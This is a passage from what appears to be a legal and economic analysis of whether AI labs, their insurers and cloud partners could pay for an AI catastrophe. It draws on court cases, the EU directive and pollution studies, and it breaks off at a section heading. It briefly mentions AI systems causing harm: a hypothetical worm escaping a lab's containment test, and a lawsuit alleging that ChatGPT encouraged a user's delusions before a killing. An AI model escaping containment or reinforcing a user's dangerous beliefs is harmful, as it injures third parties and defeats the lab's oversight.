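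The ruling only preserves whatever claims the victims already have against a cloud partner, and they still have to prove them. The Court also left open what should happen if a plan pays the claims against the outsider in full.

Some claims against a partner belong to the bankrupt lab itself, such as a claim that the partner wrongly took money out of it. In some states, a claim to pierce the corporate veil may also belong to the lab. The lab's bankruptcy estate can settle these claims for all the creditors, with the court's approval. *Purdue* therefore helps victims most when they accuse the partner of directly harming them.

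### What insurers would pay

Insurance would currently cover very little of a disaster's cost. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the damage from the $50 billion worm. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. That would keep some cash available for victims, but it wouldn't increase the labs' total funds.

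Labs also buy ordinary business insurance. Trout mentions policies that might pay if an AI agent makes an expensive mistake for a client, if AI built into a physical product injures someone, or if an agent creates a security flaw. Few of these policies mention AI, but brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents that had happened by 2025. American courts also tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

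Insurance may not cover much of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If the worm shut down a power grid, the lab's insurer would probably refuse to pay for that part of the damage. Policies also limit how much the insurer pays for a single incident, however many people sue. If fifty customers sue over one data breach and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. A worm with millions of victims might also count as one incident.

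Insurers have also begun to exclude claims related to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. If such exclusions become common, victims' own insurance may not pay either, and victims will depend more on compensation from the lab.

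Anthropic likewise warned investors before going public that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed some promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. After a disaster, those parties could compete with the victims for Anthropic's money.

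### The $1.5 billion copyright settlement

The best real test of a lab's ability to pay came in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers who had sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. According to Sellers, its insurance didn't cover the full amount. But Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors at a valuation of $183 billion, and it could pay the settlement in instalments. It then grew faster than ever, so a loss of this size evidently didn't threaten it even in 2025.

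The settlement is weaker evidence of what Anthropic could have paid if it had lost in court. It covered nearly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement, or over $70 billion in total, several times what Anthropic had just raised. The authors may have accepted less because they knew Anthropic couldn't pay anything close to that, as Hansmann and Kraakman would predict. But the usual legal minimum is $750 per book, and a jury might have awarded close to that, so $3,000 may have been a fair compromise.

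A copyright claim is also easier for a lab to pay than damages for a disaster. Customers kept using Claude, and investors kept buying Anthropic's shares, despite how the company had obtained some books. Both might stop if it owed damages for a computer worm that had shut down hospitals.

### How large a disaster each company could pay for

In October 2025 Friedman argued that no AI firm could be expected to pay alone for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. That claim already looked doubtful for Alphabet or Microsoft, and it may no longer be true of Anthropic, which probably has more than $125 billion in cash. But after paying, Anthropic would struggle to meet its computing bills and would need help from investors or lenders to survive.

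Anthropic and OpenAI would both almost certainly run out of money if faced with a $1 trillion claim. Insurance couldn't cover the rest, because all American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which has to support every home, car and business policy they have sold. The largest cloud companies are worth trillions of dollars, so one of them might pay much of a $1 trillion claim by borrowing heavily and selling shares, provided the disaster hadn't also crashed the stock market. A cloud partner could cover only a small part of the harm from a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which Friedman puts at $16 trillion.

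The liability shield therefore makes the most difference to compensation when a disaster causes more damage than the lab can pay for, but not more than its partner can. For a small start-up, this range of damages begins at less than $1 billion. For OpenAI it might begin at around $20 billion if investors lost confidence, and for Anthropic somewhere above $100 billion. It ends at perhaps $1 trillion or a little more, where the partner starts to run out of money too.

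The table assumes that the company is liable for the full amount and has to pay soon. "Large cloud company" means Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft, in a case where a court has held it liable.

| Damages | Commercial insurance | Small start-up | OpenAI | Anthropic | Large cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Possible to buy, but well above OpenAI's reported cover | Probably not | Yes | Yes, from cash | Yes |
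| $20 billion | About the most that insurers could cover for one company | No | Probably, with investors' help | Yes, from cash | Yes |
| $100 billion | Only a fraction | No | Only if investors put in far more than it is now trying to raise | Probably, but it would need new money to meet its other commitments | Probably, with some borrowing |
| $1 trillion | A tiny fraction | No | No | No | Perhaps most of it |
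| $10 trillion or more | Almost none | No | No | No | No |

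## Can courts hold the cloud partner liable?

People harmed by an AI lab can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil and hold the lab's cloud partner liable. They can also sue the partner for its own conduct: taking part in the lab's decisions, supplying part of a defective product, knowingly helping the lab do wrong, or selling the lab's model. Courts have said little about how these theories apply to AI, and the most informative case ended in a settlement.

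### Piercing the veil

To pierce the corporate veil in Florida, victims must show that a shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the shareholder used it fraudulently or for another improper purpose, and that this misuse injured them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out this test and noted that owning and controlling a company's shares isn't enough. Delaware's test also requires fraud or a similar injustice, and it would probably apply to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are incorporated there.

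People harmed by Anthropic would probably fail to show that Amazon or Google dominates the company, because both have so few votes. People harmed by OpenAI would have much the same trouble with Microsoft, which doesn't choose OpenAI's directors. Courts don't normally treat a powerful supplier as the owner of its customer, even when the customer is a lab that has to listen to the supplier because it depends on its data centres.

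Improper purpose would be harder still to prove. Courts look at whether the owners left the company with far too little money for its business, mixed its funds with their own or ignored corporate formalities. A lab that had $131 billion of cash in October is not a shell company. SpaceX would have a weaker defence over SpaceXAI because a parent can easily dominate a subsidiary it wholly owns, but the victims would still need evidence of misuse.

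### The partner's own part in the wrong

Limited liability protects shareholders from liability for their company's wrongs, but not for their own. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1998. The government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up the ground at a Michigan chemical plant, which had polluted it for years and which its subsidiary had run. The Court held that the parent would owe the subsidiary's share only if the government could pierce the veil. But the parent would be liable in its own right if it had managed or directed the plant's pollution-related operations, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

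Under *Bestfoods*, a parent's liability depends on its dealings with the plant, not on how tightly it controls the subsidiary. A parent can monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming liable. If someone sits on both boards, courts presume they are acting for the subsidiary when doing its business. The justices were more interested in one of the parent's environmental managers, who held no post at the subsidiary but had played a large part in how the plant dealt with toxic risks. They sent the case back for closer review of that manager's actions.

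This reasoning suggests that Reid Hoffman's seats on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI would not have made Microsoft liable for OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft would face a much greater risk of liability if one of its engineers told OpenAI how to run a containment test.

*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, so it doesn't directly govern tort claims, but state courts reason in a similar way. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA*, a 2007 Illinois case, the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed spending cuts that the parent company had demanded. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it imposes a budget strategy through its own specific directions, going beyond what owners normally do and disregarding the subsidiary's interests, but not merely for setting a tight budget.

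Google's right to hold back money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets looks like an ordinary investor's condition. The families' argument in *Forsythe* would fit much better if an Amazon manager ordered Anthropic to skip a safety test to free up machines.

A company that voluntarily takes on safety work for another business may also owe strangers reasonable care in doing it, for example if doing it badly increases the danger or if others rely on it. In the worm case, a partner that had agreed to watch the test environment for suspicious traffic could be liable for watching carelessly, even though it had no duty to watch before it agreed.

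How much the partner would then owe depends on the state. Suppose a jury finds the partner 5% to blame for the $50 billion worm and the lab 95%. In Florida, a careless defendant generally pays only its own share, so the partner would owe $2.5 billion. In California, defendants who share the blame for an injury are each liable for all of the victim's economic losses, so the partner could owe the $30 billion that the lab can't pay.

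### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia*, a court considered whether a cloud company could be liable for a model that another company had released. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the start-up that made the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She also sued Google's parent, Alphabet, but later dropped that claim.

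According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI's two founders developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much into what such a model wrote. Google still encouraged the two to stay and keep developing the technology. They left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that they formed the start-up to bypass Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand.

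In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying the start-up with specialised AI chips and received a convertible note. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's model. It rehired the founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the note. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company".

Some of these facts are less damaging to Google than they look. Sewell began using the app a month before the cloud deal, and the licensing deal can't have contributed to his death because it came five months afterward. The case also differs from the larger partnerships in the direction the technology moved. The start-up's model allegedly originated at Google, whereas Microsoft gets its models from OpenAI.

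Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and that the complaint identified no proprietary Google part in the app. It also said that investing in a company and selling it services isn't aiding and abetting, and denied knowing of any wrongdoing by the start-up.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claims that Google was liable as a component part manufacturer and for aiding and abetting. At that stage, before hearing any evidence, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to make the defendant liable. Her order therefore shows what kind of conduct might make a cloud company liable, but it does not establish what Google did.

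She also allowed the claim that Shazeer and De Freitas were the start-up's alter egos to proceed for the time being, but only to decide whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. She did not apply the veil-piercing test to Google.

### Supplying a component

A company that supplies part of a product can be liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helped integrate the part into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

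Conway thought Google would have supplied nothing if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She compared this to generic drug makers copying a brand-name company's label. But Garcia alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The complaint also said the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips, and Conway treated this as evidence that Google had also helped build its technology into the product.

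This is a generous reading of "substantial". Conway herself cited an earlier case in which a car-seat maker had designed its seats with the carmaker, but the court found that the seat maker had not taken a substantial part in building them into the car. A cloud provider that rents chips to a start-up seems less involved than that.

A partner that supplies only computing would also have a good defence against this kind of claim. The alleged defect in Character.AI was that its model imitated a person too well, and changing the speed of the chips wouldn't have fixed that. In the worm case, the victims would have to show that something the partner supplied made the lab's model or its containment unsafe. They might be able to show this if the partner supplied a faulty network barrier, but not if it supplied only a data centre that worked as promised.

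In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman raised the separate worry that any company letting others build on its model might be strictly liable for whatever they made with it. That would hurt labs more than cloud companies, since labs' models end up inside thousands of other products. Goldman thought it would push labs to offer only their own finished products, leaving even fewer companies in control of the industry.

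### Knowing and substantial help

To prove aiding and abetting, victims must show that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant actually knew about it and gave substantial assistance. A defendant that carelessly overlooked warning signs isn't liable, and routine business services don't count as substantial assistance.

The main authority on routine services is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that Islamic State supporters used their platforms, but treated those users like any others and had no particular connection to the attack.

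Conway saw two differences. Twitter's service was open to anyone, whereas Google had allegedly supplied computing that was available only to sophisticated customers and tailored to Character.AI's needs. Google had also allegedly studied the dangers of LaMDA, so its research could show that it knew the start-up was releasing a defective product. She compared this to a Ponzi scheme case in which a bank's fraud investigator had examined the fraudster's accounts and found unusual activity.

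NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade associations, asked the judge to let Google appeal immediately. They argued that the tailoring meant only that Character.AI had chosen and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. If that made Google liable, they argued, a company that processed payments or delivered web pages for a harmful app could be liable too, although it can't check what all its customers are doing.

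Goldman doubted the evidence of Google's knowledge because the company's concerns dated from 2021, and either Google or Character.AI might have dealt with them before Sewell used the app. Google could have introduced evidence that they had later in the case.

The criticism about knowledge seems logically right to me, whatever the evidence would have shown, because someone can know that an early model had a flaw without knowing that a later product still had it.

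The point about customisation is weaker for the big labs, since $110 billion of computing is not a standard purchase. But a data centre built for a lab supports all of the lab's work, safe or dangerous, and *Taamneh* requires culpable participation in the wrong itself. The Supreme Court reinforced this in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers. A claim against a cloud partner would therefore probably depend on what the partner knew about a specific danger.

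### How the case ended

Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said the case would go forward even if a higher court reversed her.

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle it and four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

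Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and other judges are free to ignore it. The companies did not announce how much each would pay, so Google's share could have been large or trivial. Still, Google, which said it was only an investor and supplier, spent more than a year defending the case and then joined the settlement. Once a claim like this gets past the first stage, the cloud partner faces demands for its internal documents and a possible jury trial, so it may prefer to pay a settlement even if it expects to win.

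### Suits that name Microsoft

The most important pending claim against a cloud partner concerns the death of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The complaint also targets unnamed OpenAI employees and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). (The bank is the executor of Adams's estate.)

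The complaint describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Like the worm's victims, Adams was harmed by a model someone else was using.

Soelberg was using GPT-4o, which Microsoft allegedly approved for release despite knowing that OpenAI had shortened its testing. The complaint calls GPT-4o an "unsafe model" that Microsoft "endorsed and helped bring to market". OpenAI's published description of GPT-4o thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for "their partnership on safe deployment" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

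That acknowledgement supports the claim that Microsoft was involved, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft was careless. Much will depend on whether Microsoft could have stopped the release. If it could, its decision helped to cause whatever followed. If it could only give advice, OpenAI might have released GPT-4o regardless, and the estate would struggle to show that Microsoft's approval made any difference.

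The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven other ChatGPT suits, despite the estate's objection. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that all twelve then had to wait for a new judge to take charge. The pause covered challenges to the complaints, the stage at which Google tried and failed to be dismissed from *Garcia*. The group was still expected to grow in October, and no ruling on the claim against Microsoft has been reported. Microsoft is an unusual defendant here because the eight suits in the original request for grouping named only OpenAI companies and Altman.

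Soelberg's own estate has a separate case in federal court, focused on his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that a judge declined in April 2026 to pause it because the state case might not settle all the issues. ChatGPT users are also suing Microsoft over its former exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI, but that suit concerns competition, not injuries. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge threw out the antitrust claim.

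State governments have mostly sued the labs rather than their cloud partners. Eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes them as suits against OpenAI and does not mention a cloud partner. The Florida Attorney General's June complaint names five OpenAI entities and Altman. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit over Character.AI as one against the start-up, not Google.

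The states' choice of defendants doesn't show that cloud partners are shielded from victims' claims. The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public that its products were safe. Microsoft didn't make those statements, so it would be an odd defendant even if it had helped approve every release.

### Selling the lab's model

A cloud partner that sells a lab's model may be strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect in it, because many American states apply that rule to every seller, including retailers that never opened the product's packaging.

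Amazon has already fought over this rule in its retail business. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, a 2020 California case, a laptop battery exploded and burned a customer. Another company had listed the battery on Amazon's website, but Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. The appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable. The highest courts in Texas and Ohio have sided with Amazon in similar cases.

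Amazon's Bedrock service has some of the same features, since Amazon runs it and bills the customers who use Claude there. Microsoft is more exposed to liability with Copilot, which it sells under its own name.

Many states protect sellers that had nothing to do with the defect, but some withdraw that protection when the manufacturer can't pay. In Washington, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, a seller takes on the manufacturer's liability if the victim has no solvent manufacturer to sue, or if the seller sold the product under its own brand. Insolvency rules like this let victims collect from the cloud partner when the AI lab can't pay, though a Washington court wouldn't necessarily apply Washington law to people injured elsewhere.

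All of this applies only if a model counts as a product. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Goldman called the distinction nonsensical, arguing that one can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Other courts have split over whether social media platforms are products.

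The original worm escaped from a test, so its victims couldn't use this route. Suppose instead that a business customer bought access to Claude through Bedrock, and the customer's agent accidentally released the worm. A hospital whose equipment the worm destroyed might have a claim against Amazon as a seller. A company that lost only income probably wouldn't, since product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

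### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too hard to prove.

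The directive treats a company that puts its own name or trademark on a product as the manufacturer. Microsoft would therefore probably be liable for a defective Copilot even if the fault lay in OpenAI's model. If both companies were liable, a victim could claim full compensation from either, and no contract between the companies could reduce that claim.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. Components include "related services", meaning digital services without which a product couldn't perform one of its functions. Cloud hosting might fit that description, since Claude can't respond to users without a data centre. But the hosting would have to be defective, so a cloud company whose machines and security worked properly would have a strong defence.

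An ordinary distributor is liable only if it fails to identify the manufacturer, or another responsible company in the EU, within a month of being asked. Amazon could usually avoid liability for Claude by naming Anthropic's European representative. Avoiding liability would be harder if a court decided that Amazon had itself brought Claude into the EU market, because importers are liable alongside non-EU manufacturers. The directive does not make anyone liable merely for owning shares in a manufacturer.

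The directive would do little for the worm's victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for injuries, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A hospital couldn't claim for its computers, though an injured patient might be able to claim. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product it never put on the market. If the liable companies are insolvent, the directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to.

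### "Affiliate" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both mention the "affiliates" of AI developers, but the term almost certainly doesn't cover their cloud partners.

California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that directly or indirectly controls a company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely, including this reliance on control. A minority shareholder without voting rights doesn't normally control a company. Lawyers might argue that a supplier controls a lab through its contracts, but Anthropic buys computing from three rival cloud companies, so it is hard to argue that any one of them controls it. SpaceX is clearly an affiliate of SpaceXAI because it owns the company.

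Calling a cloud partner an affiliate would also change very little. The laws use affiliates mainly to decide whether a developer is large enough for the strictest duties. The threshold is $500 million in revenue, counting the developer and its affiliates together. OpenAI and Anthropic exceed that on their own. An affiliate as large as Amazon would bring a small lab extra duties, but those duties would still fall on the lab. Neither law makes an affiliate liable for harm that the developer causes.

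### Does the law discourage partners from checking?

A partner's exposure depends much more on what it does than on how many shares it owns.

| What the partner does | Most likely claim | Risk of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Owns non-voting shares | Veil piercing | Very low |
| Rents out standard computing that works | Aiding and abetting | Low |
| Supplies tailored computing while knowing of a specific danger | Aiding and abetting | Unsettled, though *Garcia* allowed such a claim to proceed |
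| Contributes technology to the model | Component part liability | Moderate, if the technology caused the defect |
| Approves releases or runs safety checks | Negligence | Substantial, if it was careless and its decision mattered |
| Sells the model under its own name | Product liability | Highest, where courts treat models as products |

Liability law gives cloud partners a reason to stay out of a lab's safety work, because a partner that collects its fees and asks no questions is harder to sue. A partner that studies the lab's safety tests may learn about a danger, and an aiding and abetting claim requires that knowledge. If it helps decide whether a model is safe to release, victims can accuse it of deciding carelessly.

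Suppose a partner owns 15% of a lab with $20 billion at stake. The partner's engineers could halve a 1% risk of the $50 billion worm by reviewing the lab's containment. This would reduce expected harm by $250 million but save the partner only $15 million through its shares. Now suppose that doing the review creates a one-in-ten chance that, if the worm escapes anyway, a court will make the partner pay the $30 billion the lab can't. That adds $15 million to the partner's expected costs, so the partner gains nothing from the review even if it is free.

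If the partner had to pay the missing $30 billion whether or not it had checked, the same review would save it $165 million. Liability discourages checking only when a partner must have checked to be held liable. Some proposals to widen liability would remove that requirement.

Courts can already hold a cloud partner liable when it sells products built on a lab's model. Microsoft can be liable for a defective Copilot whether or not it tested the underlying model, so testing can only help it. This may be one reason its safety teams worked on GPT-4o. A partner that only rents out computing power doesn't have this reason to test.

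The deterrent is also weaker than the example suggests when the lab can pay. Anthropic could cover the whole $50 billion itself, so a court would be less likely to make Amazon pay. *Bestfoods* also lets an owner monitor performance and set general policies, so Amazon could probably ask for Anthropic's test results and discuss them without becoming responsible for the lab's decisions, as long as it didn't make those decisions itself or ignore a specific danger it had found.

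Ramakrishnan expects the fear of tort claims to discourage labs from investigating and disclosing risks. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on the labs to discover those risks, and he wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to check their work. The same fear could discourage a cloud partner even more easily, since nobody currently requires it to investigate. There is no direct evidence, however, that any cloud company has avoided safety reviews for fear of being sued.

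## Do firms protected from liability take less care? Evidence from other industries

In other industries, firms have generally done less to prevent harm when someone else would bear part of the cost. Most of the evidence concerns pollution, and the study with the legal setting closest to a liability shield has a serious statistical problem. Nobody has measured the effect on AI labs, and separately owned labs don't appear to get worse grades from experts for their safety practices.

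### Polluting subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*

The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Bestfoods* made it harder to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution, but it changed the law in only part of the United States. Some federal appeals courts had been holding parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or could have controlled it. Others already required the government to pierce the corporate veil. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference to test whether protecting parents leads to more pollution.

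Using data from 1994 to 2003, they compared plants in areas where the ruling strengthened parents' protection with plants in areas where it changed little. The data came from a federal register in which plants report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release. The data covered nearly 7,000 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They mainly compared plants with the same parent, so a parent's general attitude to pollution can't explain the result. They concentrated on chemicals released into the ground, the main target of the clean-up law.

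These releases rose by an estimated 5% to 9% in the five years after the ruling, and by about 17% where the parent was a listed company. Plants without a parent company showed no increase. The subsidiaries' output and employment barely changed, so higher production doesn't explain the rise. They were doing less to prevent pollution. Improvements to their production processes, such as modified equipment, became 15% to 35% less common, depending on the calculation.

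The increase came from subsidiaries with poor credit, as the theory of the judgment-proof firm predicts. A solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up, so its parent's protection makes no difference. The increase was also about three times as large where the parent itself was close to financial distress. These narrower comparisons are weaker evidence because the firms also differed in other ways. Investors apparently expected parents to benefit. Shares in the parents with the most affected plants gained about 1% relative to those of other parents around the court hearing, though the decision itself had no such effect.

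### The problem with zeros

Nearly 85% of the entries in the pollution data are zeros, because most plants release a given chemical into the air or water and put none of it in the ground. To handle the zeros, Akey and Appel added one to the number of pounds before taking the logarithm. This method is common, but it gives a lot of weight to tiny releases. An increase from zero to ten pounds raises the measure by 2.4, whereas an increase from 100,000 to 200,000 pounds raises it by only 0.7. The reported 5% to 9% is a percentage of the average logarithm, so it doesn't mean 5% to 9% more pounds of toxic waste.

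Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, re-analysed the same data with Poisson regression, which handles zeros without this adjustment. The estimated effect of the ruling changed from a clear increase of 0.047 to a decrease of 0.050, with a standard error of 0.138. That result is compatible with anything from roughly a 27% fall in pollution to a 25% rise. The re-analysis shows how much Akey and Appel's estimate depends on the choice of method, but it is too imprecise to show that they were wrong. Cohn and colleagues re-ran only the simplest version of the analysis, without the comparison between plants of the same parent company.

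Poisson regression may not be the right method either. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that it can perform badly when data contain many zeros and the amount of random variation differs between observations. The paper proposes choosing a method by how well it predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Its examples are corporate defaults, credit ratings, patents and property investments, so it remains unclear which method suits pollution data.

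The finding about prevention is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a logarithm. Akey and Appel recorded only whether each plant had improved its process for each chemical. Prevention is also closer to what economists mean by care. The study is therefore decent evidence that protected parents let their subsidiaries take less care, but much weaker evidence about how many extra pounds of waste resulted.

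### Passing the hazard to a smaller company

Ringleb and Wiggins thought large companies were handing risky work to small ones. That alone wouldn't make the work more dangerous, since specialists could be better at it.

An oil or gas company is supposed to plug a well it has finished with. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, but an unplugged well can leak. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a recent paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that companies often sell wells, especially those that bring in little revenue, and that these low-revenue wells are particularly likely to go to companies with low revenues of their own. In the years after a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells that weren't sold, but their owners are less likely to plug them. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large,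 profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

Small buyers would probably get more oil from old wells if they were simply better at running them. Because output is similar, it is more likely that sellers benefit partly by avoiding the plugging bill. But companies choose which wells to sell, and they may know that some will be unusually expensive to plug, so the lower plugging rate could partly reflect the wells rather than their new owners.

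Pollution within corporate groups follows a similar pattern. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of companies in a chemical group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The causation may run at least partly the other way, because groups with dirtier operations have more reason to add layers.

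### Texas drillers who had to post a bond

One can also test the theory in reverse, by making firms that could previously escape their debts put up money in advance. Texas did this in 2001 with a law requiring every oil and gas operator to provide a bond or similar guarantee to pay for environmental damage if the operator couldn't. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened to the industry.

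The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each operator became subject to it only when its annual licence came up for renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them. Boomhower could therefore compare similar firms in the same month, some with a bond and some without one yet. Four-fifths of Texas operators had revenue of less than about $1 million a year.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that about 10% of firms up for renewal would have left the industry even without the bond requirement, which raised that share by five or six percentage points. Nearly all the extra departures were among small firms. In the smallest fifth, 28% left in 2002, compared with 17% the year before. In the largest fifth, 7% left in both years. Small firms that obtained a bond cut their output by about 5%.

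Firms leaving the industry also abandoned fewer wells. Before the requirement, they left the state with about 16 unplugged wells a month, and afterwards about three. Among small firms, the number of wells abandoned per lease fell by about two-thirds. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. These environmental results depend more on comparing outcomes before and after the change, so other events could have contributed.

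Some of the improvement came from firms becoming more careful and some from careless firms leaving the market. *Risky Business*, the American Economic Association's 2019 summary, notes that the drillers with the worst records left and that production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. Violations by large drillers didn't noticeably change, as Shavell's model predicts for firms that could already pay for the damage they were likely to cause.

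For AI, this suggests that a similar requirement would affect a start-up worth $50 million much more than Anthropic, at least for harm that Anthropic could pay for. A large Texas driller could easily pay for a leaking well, but no lab could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so for harm on that scale even the biggest labs are in the same position as the small drillers.

### Who insures the fuel tank

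Boomhower studied firms that had offered victims little financial protection until a bond became compulsory. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Yin, Kunreuther and White studied a switch from public to private protection. American petrol stations must show that they can pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks. Many states helped by setting up public funds that covered the clean-up and charged owners much the same whether their tanks were new or rusting. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, and station owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old, leak-prone tanks.

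The study followed individual stations over 14 years and compared Michigan with nearby states that kept their funds. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to those states. The study estimates that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million. The insurers didn't need to inspect every station, because higher premiums gave owners a reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked.

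The study isn't a direct test of limited liability, because it doesn't compare insured owners with owners who couldn't be made to pay. It also relies heavily on Michigan, whose owners may have differed from those in other states in how they reported leaks or how quickly they were closing old stations anyway. But it shows that having money available for victims isn't enough to make firms careful. The public funds paid for clean-up, and owners still had little reason to replace a bad tank.

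Trout explains both results by separating two effects of insurance. Insurance makes a firm less careful because the insurer will pay, but the insurer can reverse this by pricing the risk, setting conditions or monitoring the firm. Michigan's insurers evidently did enough of this. A cloud partner that had to pay for its lab's accidents would be in a similar position to an insurer, and would make the lab more careful only if it responded to what the lab did.

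### Shareholders who had to pay twice

Making cloud partners pay for a lab's accidents would mean extending shareholders' liability, as American banking once did. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many banks faced "double liability". If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. The rules differed between states and types of bank, so researchers can compare banks under different rules.

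*The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (Esty, 1998) found that banks with stricter shareholder liability held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to take on more risk when their own finances worsened, which is when shareholders protected by limited liability have the most reason to gamble. However, the people at risk were mostly depositors, who could choose their bank, and banks that wanted a reputation for safety may have preferred the stricter rules. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that owners who could lose more than their investment run a more cautious business.

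### When lenders were liable for their borrowers' pollution

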